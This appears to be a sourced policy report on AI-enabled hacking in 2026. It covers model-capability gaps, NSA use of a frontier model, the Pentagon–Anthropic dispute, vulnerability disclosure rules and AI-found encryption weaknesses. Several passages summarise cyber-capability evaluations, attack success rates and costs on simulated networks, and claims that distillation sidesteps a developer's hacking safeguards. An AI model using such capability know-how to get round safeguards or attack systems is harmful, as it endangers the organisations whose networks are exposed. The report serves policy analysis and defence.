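On the curve, these exploits were ready before day zero, when every system is exposed, so users can't protect themselves by updating promptly. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers protect users by keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and by shipping them sooner. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make future attacks of this kind harder. One fix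 can therefore block several exploits, which is a reason not to take "one flaw is enough" too literally.

### How far behind are the followers?

GLM-5.3 came out in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders with early access to the best American models have roughly that long to find and fix flaws before other people can look for them with comparable tools. If organisations take 43 days on average to patch, only about 6 per cent of systems on the curve are still exposed after four months, but the delay is almost no help to a police force that runs mostly legacy systems.

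Published estimates of the gap between leaders and followers differ mainly because they measure different things. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports Stanford University's estimate of the percentage gap in general performance between the top American and Chinese models. That percentage doesn't show how long China would need to catch up. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index and measures how many months Chinese models have trailed American ones. It also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights.

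These all measure general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only hacking. It found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on 70 narrow tasks. On a simulated network, called a range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025). AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks to test models on. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking version of Epoch AI's index. The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers three new ranges and an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

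| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Caixin Global | Top American and Chinese models, general ability | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
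| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, hacking | About 4 months between releases, 5 until anyone could download it |

Barry's gap is larger than AISI's latest one mostly because the two counts start from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Those two models came out four to five months before GLM-5.3, which shows how fast Z.ai followed. They came out six to seven months before Epoch AI published the comparison in October, which shows how old the best downloadable hacking ability was by then.

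Estimates of the lag between models also depend on the point of comparison. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that models rarely have identical scores, so an analyst has to compare a model with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a trend line. Because new models arrive every few weeks or months, that choice can easily move an estimate by a month.

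A model that is only months behind on average can still lack the most dangerous skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the top level, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

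The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for K3's lag. American officials accuse Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's safeguards block most answers about advanced hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise says much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If this explanation is right, safeguards slow imitators as well as criminals. It is plausible but untested. The delay was also short, as K3.1 Pro came out three months later and matched Mythos 5.

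K3.1 Pro did this even though Moonshot had measured the model's ability to write exploits and reduced it before publishing the files, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). So the gap between released models may overstate the gap between the companies' abilities.

The table also leaves out models that testers could not access. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, says in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that it is quite possible the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". He offers no evidence, and outsiders could not easily supply any.

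### When good enough becomes useful

Followers can become dangerous without catching up with the leaders. In August 2026, XBOW reported that mid-tier models, including GLM-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had become strong at many hacking tasks. Six months earlier, such models had struggled with moderately complex jobs. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said they were crossing a threshold at which they become worth using, more than they were catching up with the frontier. GPT-5.5, which XBOW now considers close to the frontier, missed 10 per cent of vulnerabilities, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-5.

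Once a model crosses that threshold, a low price can make up for low reliability. A full run on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten runs, and at that rate, 22 runs would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

On a monitored network, however, 21 failed attempts before a success would give the security team 21 chances to notice the attack, so cheap models help most against organisations without such monitoring.

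### What a large agency keeps

When everyone has similar models, an agency with more computers can run more copies of them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Most of it belongs to private companies, so a spy agency can't simply take it over, but renting is easier when the computers already exist. How the agents are organised also matters. In an Anthropic experiment that Johnson describes, a coordinated team of agents found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while agents working separately found 21. The coordinated team used about four times as much text.

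A large agency also has secret access to systems it broke into years ago. Patching the flaw it used to get in doesn't remove a backdoor it installed afterwards. Its unused zero-days will be less durable, because others can find the same flaws. At the old rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, a zero-day has about a 75 per cent chance of staying private for five years. If AI raised the rate to an illustrative 50 per cent, the chance would fall to 3 per cent. The agencies with the biggest collections have the most to lose.

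Knowledge of targets lasts longer, and it doesn't come with a downloaded model. QTFY, the Chinese contractor, had nearly a decade of internet scans, and the Binance thieves spent months learning which engineers handled the wallets. An agency may also know which ministry official reads important cables, and have someone working inside the ministry.

Staff matter for similar reasons. In a RUSI commentary, Aybars Tuncdogan compares AI with Metasploit and other hacking tools that became popular in the 2000s. Attackers and defenders both adopted them, and the advantage moved to whatever the tools couldn't do. Tuncdogan expects it to move next to niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and insiders. Established agencies are strong in all three. The comparison would fail if AI learned the niche skills too, and AISI's results on industrial equipment suggest that it has started to.

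### Superpowers, middle powers, poor states and gangs

The United States has the best models, the most computers and capable agencies, so its lead in espionage won't disappear just because a Chinese model is only five months behind. It also has a great many companies, towns and hospitals to defend, and most of them will never get to use Mythos. China is behind in models but has long experience of hacking at scale, so a good enough model may serve it nearly as well as the best one. For both countries, the models probably matter less for spying than for defending ordinary organisations, which have no secret access or skilled staff to fall back on.

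Middle powers such as Britain gain a lot on offence, because they can download for free what they could not have afforded to build. Defence is harder, because they need the best models to find flaws before others do, and foreign companies own those models. Tuncdogan proposes a British-controlled platform that sends ordinary work to the best commercial models and keeps secret code on models that Britain runs itself. This would work only if the second-best model were good enough for the most sensitive systems. With a lag of four to seven months, relying on that model is reasonable for routine checks but risky in a crisis.

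A poor state can now afford a modest hacking service. A few competent people with an open-weight model could spy on a neighbour's ministries if they are badly protected. The same state probably has old systems and few people to repair them, so its own ministries are just as vulnerable. Such countries can do more harm to one another but are no safer, because attacking is cheap and defending is expensive.

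Criminal gangs have the least need for frontier AI. Suppose that a small firm would pay a $20,000 ransom, and that an attempt has a 5 per cent chance of ending in payment. The attempt is worth $1,000 on average. A hacker whose time is worth $100 an hour would lose money by spending 20 hours on it, but a $46 run by an AI agent would be profitable. The work needed to rob small firms has long protected those with weak security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns that "trailing-edge" organisations, which patch slowly, run old software and have few security staff, can't count on this protection for much longer.

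## How do spy agencies use AI hacking tools, and why does this worry other capitals?

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, has had Claude Mythos since the spring of 2026. It has used the model to test American networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. No public evidence shows that Mythos has been used in a live operation. Other governments still have reason to worry, because some of them rely on the American company that makes Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems.

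### What the NSA has done with Mythos

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model. It cited two sources, one of whom said the agency was one of the unnamed organisations. Reuters could not verify the report at the time (*US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026), but in May several people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Defense One (*‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

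*Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA began with its own systems and then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's. Both can be defensive work. But a flaw in Microsoft's software is also a way into the networks of any foreign ministry that uses it, and the NSA's job includes breaking into those networks.

In early June, the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, adapting Mythos for offensive use and helping staff with it. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the arrangement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that the model could be used to break into networks in China or Iran. Other outlets' accounts differ on how far the NSA has gone. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,'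 report claims* says the agency is already using the model for such operations, while Curry writes that it had begun to explore doing so. Nobody has established whether Mythos or the engineers have been part of a live operation.

A *New York Times* report in August fits the cautious version better. According to the summary in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well it could identify weaknesses in the networks of the four rival states. "Evaluate" could mean that the agency built a copy of a foreign network in a laboratory, or that it probed the real one, which would already be the reconnaissance stage of an intrusion.

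### "Not in weeks but in hours"

The most famous claim about this work comes second-hand from Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) notes that Warner attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of new models before release, so he had a reason to use a dramatic example.

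*The Economist* then quoted Warner, and social media users spread the quotation as news that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, regretted leaving out caveats. Joshi thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". A US official later told him that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a network to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* also reports this correction. On 23 June a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government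 test*, also describes a test rather than an outside breach.

It is therefore fairly well established that Mythos found flaws in classified systems during an authorised test. The claims of "almost all" and "hours" still depend on one senator's memory of a conversation, and the NSA declined to comment. It is also unclear whether the testers started inside the networks. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a red team that starts inside one skips what may be the hardest step, getting in.

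### Access lost and regained

The day after Warner spoke, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone. Some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to Mythos 5, although one of Defense One's sources thought the agency could keep using earlier versions under older arrangements. The official who spoke to Joshi said the red teams had lost access to Mythos altogether, because their permission came through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

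Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore the model to "certain trusted partners" at the end of June. By late August the administration had lifted the limits that affected the NSA. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said then that it wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers, but he did not say which models it already had. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a company's own service, running a copy inside a government facility, or borrowing a model to test classified networks. The NSA would presumably prefer its own copy, because it had lost a tool overnight in June.

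### A supplier the Pentagon calls a risk

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. That label is meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems.

The dispute began over contract terms, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows it through the court's opinion. Anthropic sold Claude for national security work but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused on the second day. Hegseth made the risk determination on 3 March, and three days later the department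 ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, and SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" behind it. The California court held in August that this designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

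Anthropic has so far lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had argued that a department that dislikes a product can choose not to buy it. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that having Claude in its systems was a national security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of the danger.

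On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many, and full-court rehearings are rare. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

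The NSA could go on using Mythos because its work was exempt from the ban, according to The Decoder. In May, officials described a nearly finished classified contract that would let the agency keep using Anthropic's products. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the contract left out "any lawful use" and included a carve-out to keep the model away from Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. With these terms, the White House was ready to accept at the NSA something close to the surveillance limit that Hegseth had refused Anthropic at the Pentagon.

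The two policies are less contradictory than they look. A commander who relies on Claude in a war needs it to work that day, while a team testing networks can wait a week. This explains why the Pentagon would fear depending on Anthropic, but not why it would fear betrayal by the company. If Anthropic's influence over its models endangers the Pentagon's ordinary systems, it makes no sense to invite its engineers into the NSA. Politics explains the policies better than the security argument does. Axios reported in April that some defence officials still distrusted the company, while others in the administration wanted the fight to end so they could use its tools. When part of the NSA did lose its access, the administration's own export order was the cause.

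### What Britain's services say

GCHQ and its sister agencies discuss defence fairly openly but say hardly anything about attack. In April, Axios noted that the NSA's British counterparts had said they could use Mythos through the AI Security Institute, though the June order also ended the institute's access. The NCSC says government teams already use frontier models to find flaws.

The most ambitious British plan is Cyber Shield, the national network of defensive AI agents that the government previewed in July. Its usefulness will depend on what the agents may do without human approval. An agent that only monitors a network and raises alarms does fairly little harm when it is wrong. One that disconnects machines by itself can stop an intruder in seconds, but a single mistake in a hospital could do as much harm as the intruder. Because AI attacks move so fast, there will be strong pressure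 to let the agents act on their own.

GCHQ and the military jointly run the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the force said that it carries out operations daily and tries to make them accountable, precise and calibrated, but it gave few examples. Precision is harder to promise when an AI agent picks its own route through a network, because its operators may not know in advance which machines it will access.

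Both countries' agencies may use AI most, day to day, to read through large amounts of data. David Imbordino, who runs the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a panel of Five Eyes officials in September that "volume has always been a problem" and that AI could let the agency "triage so much more". Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that he expects AI to speed up comparisons that now take analysts days or weeks.

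### The vulnerabilities equities process

The vulnerabilities equities process is the US government procedure for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the rules in a charter in November 2017, and they work as follows:

1. An agency that finds a new flaw, unknown to the public, reports it to a secretariat with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The NSA runs the secretariat.
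2. Within one business day, the secretariat tells the other agencies and asks whether the flaw affects them.
3. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object. If it objects, specialists from the agencies involved have seven more to reach a compromise.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It has members from ten departments and offices, including the Treasury, Commerce and the CIA, and normally meets once a month. An agency that loses can take the matter to the National Security Council.
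5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year.

The board considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. It weighs these risks against the intelligence the flaw could bring in. It also considers American business and relations with other countries.

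The process has large gaps. A flaw can stay outside it if an agency obtained the flaw under an agreement that forbids disclosure, as with some purchases from private sellers. The public also sees very little of the results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but did not say how many the government kept.

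Britain has a similar process, which GCHQ described publicly in 2018. It starts from a presumption in favour of disclosure, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees it.

When a spy agency keeps a software flaw secret, others can end up exploiting it. The NSA used EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, for years before losing control of it. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Many machines still lacked the patch in May, when the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts in England.

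### How AI changes the sum

An exploit doesn't have to leak to become dangerous, because somebody else may find the same flaw. If the chance of that is *r* a year, and stays the same, the chance that it happens within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

RAND's 2017 estimate that 5.7 per cent of flaws are rediscovered within a year is now out of date, and it may have been low even then. RAND could count only the rediscoveries that became public, so it would have missed any foreign spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws in browsers, phones and other common software were rediscovered within a year.

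The same rate, *r*, gives a rough rule for whether to keep a flaw. If the agency gains *v* from using the flaw for a year and the country loses *L* if a rival finds it, keeping it for another year makes sense only if *v* is greater than *r* × *L*. The agency can therefore tolerate a possible loss of up to 1/*r* times its gain.

| Yearly chance that someone else finds the flaw | Chance within three years | Largest loss worth risking, as a multiple of the yearly gain |
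|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND, 2017) | 16% | 17.5 |
| 20% (top of the *Taking Stock* range) | 49% | 5 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 88% | 2 |

Nobody has measured the rediscovery rate since models like Mythos appeared, and 50 per cent is only an illustration. But annual reviews suit a lower rate. At 50 per cent, someone else would find half of the flaws the board keeps before it reviewed them again.

AI also makes each flaw less valuable to its finder. An agency that can find a replacement in a week loses little by disclosing a flaw, so it has another reason to do so. Some rediscoveries will also harm no one but the agency, which loses a tool when the software maker finds the flaw first and fixes it.

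A board that meets once a month would struggle to review the volume of new flaws. Project Glasswing's participants found at least 10,000, over 250 times the number that the US government disclosed in 2023. If the NSA finds flaws at anything like that rate, the agencies will have to settle most cases by a general rule, and it will matter a great deal whether that rule is "disclose unless someone objects" or "withhold unless someone objects". None of the published accounts of the NSA's work on Microsoft systems explains what it did with the flaws it found.

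Other capitals worry about how Washington estimates *L*, the damage a rival could do. Washington will naturally think first of American companies and agencies, but a flaw in Windows exposes Germany and Japan just as much. Neither country has a seat on the board or necessarily shares in *v*.

### The case for using the tools

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have the most capable hacking tools. China and Russia already use commercial AI to break into networks. If the NSA went without such tools, it would give up the advantage without making anyone else stop, and it would know less about what the tools can do to American systems.

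Spying can also prevent attacks. In 2014, Dutch intelligence broke into the network of a Russian hacking group known as Cozy Bear, and warned the Americans when the group attacked the State Department. Dutch journalists revealed the operation in 2018. Western governments now call the group Midnight Blizzard, and Anthropic linked it to the 2026 thefts from European drone makers. Defenders who monitor only their own networks don't get warnings like that, and AI agents that could search foreign hackers' servers quickly might produce more of them.

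This is a good argument for letting spy agencies use the models, but a much weaker one for letting them do so without rules, and most of the worries are about rules.

### A company on both sides

By June, Anthropic had given about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, including European banks and governments. These organisations use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. If the *Financial Times* is right, Anthropic's engineers were at the same time helping the NSA adapt the same model for attack. Small Wars Journal expects Congress and allies to scrutinise the arrangement.

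Anthropic has not broken its own rules, since its two contract limits concerned autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, and it never promised to stay out of foreign espionage. But the surveillance limit does not protect Germans or the French, so it offers Berlin and Paris little reassurance. A foreign bank that runs Mythos on its code has to trust that what it learns about its own flaws will not reach the engineers at the NSA, though there is no evidence that such information does reach them.

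Governments have unknowingly bought compromised technology before. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, including American allies, and they rigged the machines to read the messages. Anthropic could reassure foreign customers by publishing rules that separate their data from its intelligence work and letting an outside auditor check those rules. However, the auditor would probably need a security clearance from the government the customers are worried about.

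### Surveillance and oversight

Spy agencies used to have too few people to read everything mass surveillance could collect, so most people's messages were safe because no one read them. The tools Imbordino described weaken that protection. The reported exemption for Americans' data would not help foreigners, whom American surveillance law already protects much less.

Kosiba answers that a person will always "double-, triple-check" the results for compliance with the law. If a model flags 10,000 items a day and each check takes five minutes, checking every item once would take about 104 analysts working eight-hour days, and checking three times would take more than 300. The NSA may be able to spare them, but the technology is meant to look at more than people can. Analysts will probably check samples, and compliance will depend on how well they choose them.

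In *Collateral Damage*, the charity Privacy International asks who should decide how anyone uses AI systems that can find a way into databases of people's health records and messages. It objects equally to leaving the decision to Anthropic and to sudden government orders like the one in June.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it helps decide which models qualify for early government access and is the agency that most wants them. Under an executive order from June, its director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to let the government use those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Before the order, Commerce Department officials had resisted a plan to put an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. A practical argument for giving the NSA this role is that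 few other agencies employ people who can judge a first-rate hacking tool. The order also requires the NSA's director to consult civilian offices.

Congress is supposed to oversee this through its intelligence committees, but the Warner episode is not encouraging. The public can't tell whether one of the best-briefed senators misunderstood what the NSA's director told him about a major test, or an anonymous official played down a true account.

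### Retaliation

A country that discovers an American intrusion may retaliate, and AI makes it easier to mistake spying for preparation for sabotage. If a power company finds dozens of AI agents in its network in one week, it may think an attack is about to begin, even if an NSA analyst only gave them a broad spying task. Beijing already accuses the NSA of attacks on Chinese institutions.

Anthropic could become a target as well. Foreign spies had good reason to break into the company before 2026, if only to steal its models. An intelligence service that believes Anthropic's engineers help to attack its country has a further reason, and the engineers may need to be careful about which countries they visit.

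## Who controls AI discoveries that weaken encryption?

The NSA seems to control these discoveries for now, although it has published no rule that gives it this power. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they told the US government. The NSA has reportedly asked the leading American AI companies to stop looking for more. Very few people know which encryption methods are weak, or how weak they are.

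### A flaw in the mathematics

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret even if someone is listening in. Each has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which it keeps secret. Calculating the public key from the private key is easy, but the reverse is practically impossible. In RSA, the reverse would require splitting an enormous number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm, and provides the same strength with much shorter keys. Both methods can also produce digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi and city power grids among the things cryptography protects.

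A mathematical shortcut that weakens an encryption method works against every program that uses the method, however carefully written. The maker of a program can fix an ordinary bug in it with an update, but the only fix for a shortcut is to change the method, and both ends of a connection have to support the new one. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole working life, so the owner may have to replace it.

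How much a shortcut matters depends on how much work it saves. The best publicly known attack on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, takes about 2^128 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a shortcut reduced the work to 2^100 steps, the machine would still need 40,000 years, but at 2^80 it would need 14 days. Cryptographers may call a method "broken" in either case, because the attack takes fewer steps than the method was supposed to require.

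The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, until 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else.

Those dates may be too late for some secrets, because a spy can record encrypted traffic today and read it when an attack becomes practical. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as a simple rule. If data must stay secret for *x* years, migration takes *y* years and a practical attack is *z* years away, some of the data will be exposed whenever

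*x* + *y* > *z*

A hospital that finishes migrating to new encryption in 2030 and must keep its records secret for 20 years is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2050. Replacing digital signatures is less urgent in one way, because nobody can go back and forge last year's login. But it is also harder, because a forger needs only one old key that a system still trusts.

### October to December 2026

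The NSA asked Anthropic and Google to pause AI-powered cryptography research, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said Anthropic has been in a "holding pattern" since October and Google's work came almost to a standstill in November.

OpenAI's pause was the first to become public. On 30 November, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes the report, which lists factorisation, discrete logarithms and lattice problems among the sensitive fields.

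The same day, Anthropic published research on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind these standards. Independent cryptographers judged that the attack would take far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical. Britain's NCSC agreed that the work did not threaten the standards, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

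On 2 December, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the civilian cyber agency CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators and suppliers of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the government's call.

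Many people assumed the agencies meant the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that day that the connection was unclear, but that the NSA had not changed its recommendation of the lattice-based standards.

On 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which sets civilian encryption standards, said that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported, remained confident in its post-quantum standards and wanted organisations to migrate much faster. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement seems to cover only the published lattice work. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods but did not say whether any of them had a new weakness.

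Two days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the undisclosed weaknesses had nothing to do with its lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed". The two companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They now plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027; completion had previously been several years away.

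### Which methods are weak?

Neither the agencies nor the companies have named any. Outsiders have tried to work it out, and their answers conflict.

| Who | Methods they think are affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | Assume RSA and elliptic curves | A confidential briefing |
| Filippo Valsorda, cryptography engineer | 256-bit elliptic curves, perhaps not RSA | Inference from the NSA's guidance |
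| Bruce Schneier, security expert | P-256, a 256-bit curve | One unnamed source |
| *Financial Times*, as cited by the blogger Andy Wang | Not RSA | A news report |

Valsorda (2026) gives the most detailed argument in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. This singles out 256-bit curves without naming them. It did not list RSA as a problem, and it suggested 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum method would threaten nobody until someone built a large enough quantum computer.

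The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang (2026) notes in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the agency's approved list from 2015 already left out P-256, so the NSA may have been repeating an old rule. Matishak and Martin also stress that the NSA never said the unapproved methods were broken. The NSA now accepts "hybrid" connections, which combine a 256-bit curve with a post-quantum method so that an attacker has to break both, though it used to recommend against them. This change is a better clue, because it seems to show that the agency is in a hurry.

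Prince's advice contradicts Valsorda less than the table suggests. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him telling people what to assume, not reporting what he learned in the briefing. Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Rob Joyce, who used to work at the NSA, thinks everyone is reading too much into the advisories.

256-bit elliptic curves are only the best guess at what AI may have weakened, and outsiders do not know what an attack would cost. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. Valsorda thinks "immediate and widespread" may mean that the attack is barely practical and that few organisations could afford it. If so, larger curves could delay attacks. For example, if a shortcut cut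 the work for P-256 from 2^128 steps to 2^80, and cut the exponent for P-384 in the same proportion, from 192 to 120, a machine that broke P-256 in 14 days would need about 42 billion years to break P-384. A real shortcut might not reduce both exponents in the same proportion.

### What the NSA is said to want

Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shared proposed rules with AI companies. The rules would require people in the industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The NSA would also get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

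Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, who would impose and police them, or how the NSA would enforce the clearances. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography.

The companies already do some of this voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported their findings promptly, consulted the government closely on what to disclose, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used encryption. The proposed rules would make such arrangements harder to refuse and would add security clearances, which governments often require of contractors but have rarely used to restrict theoretical science.

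The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). In the remarks quoted there, the agency did not deny asking for the pauses or proposing the rules. The pauses are quite well supported, because several news organisations reported them and, according to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), *The New York Times* also traced two of them to the NSA. The details of the rules depend on Reuters' two sources.

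### The case for control

Secrecy gives people time to switch to safer encryption. If the companies had published an attack on a common elliptic curve in October, every intelligence service and many criminals could have tried to use it before most users had a replacement. A company that finds a software flaw often keeps it quiet for about 90 days while the maker prepares a patch, but a weakness in the mathematics of encryption calls for a much longer delay.

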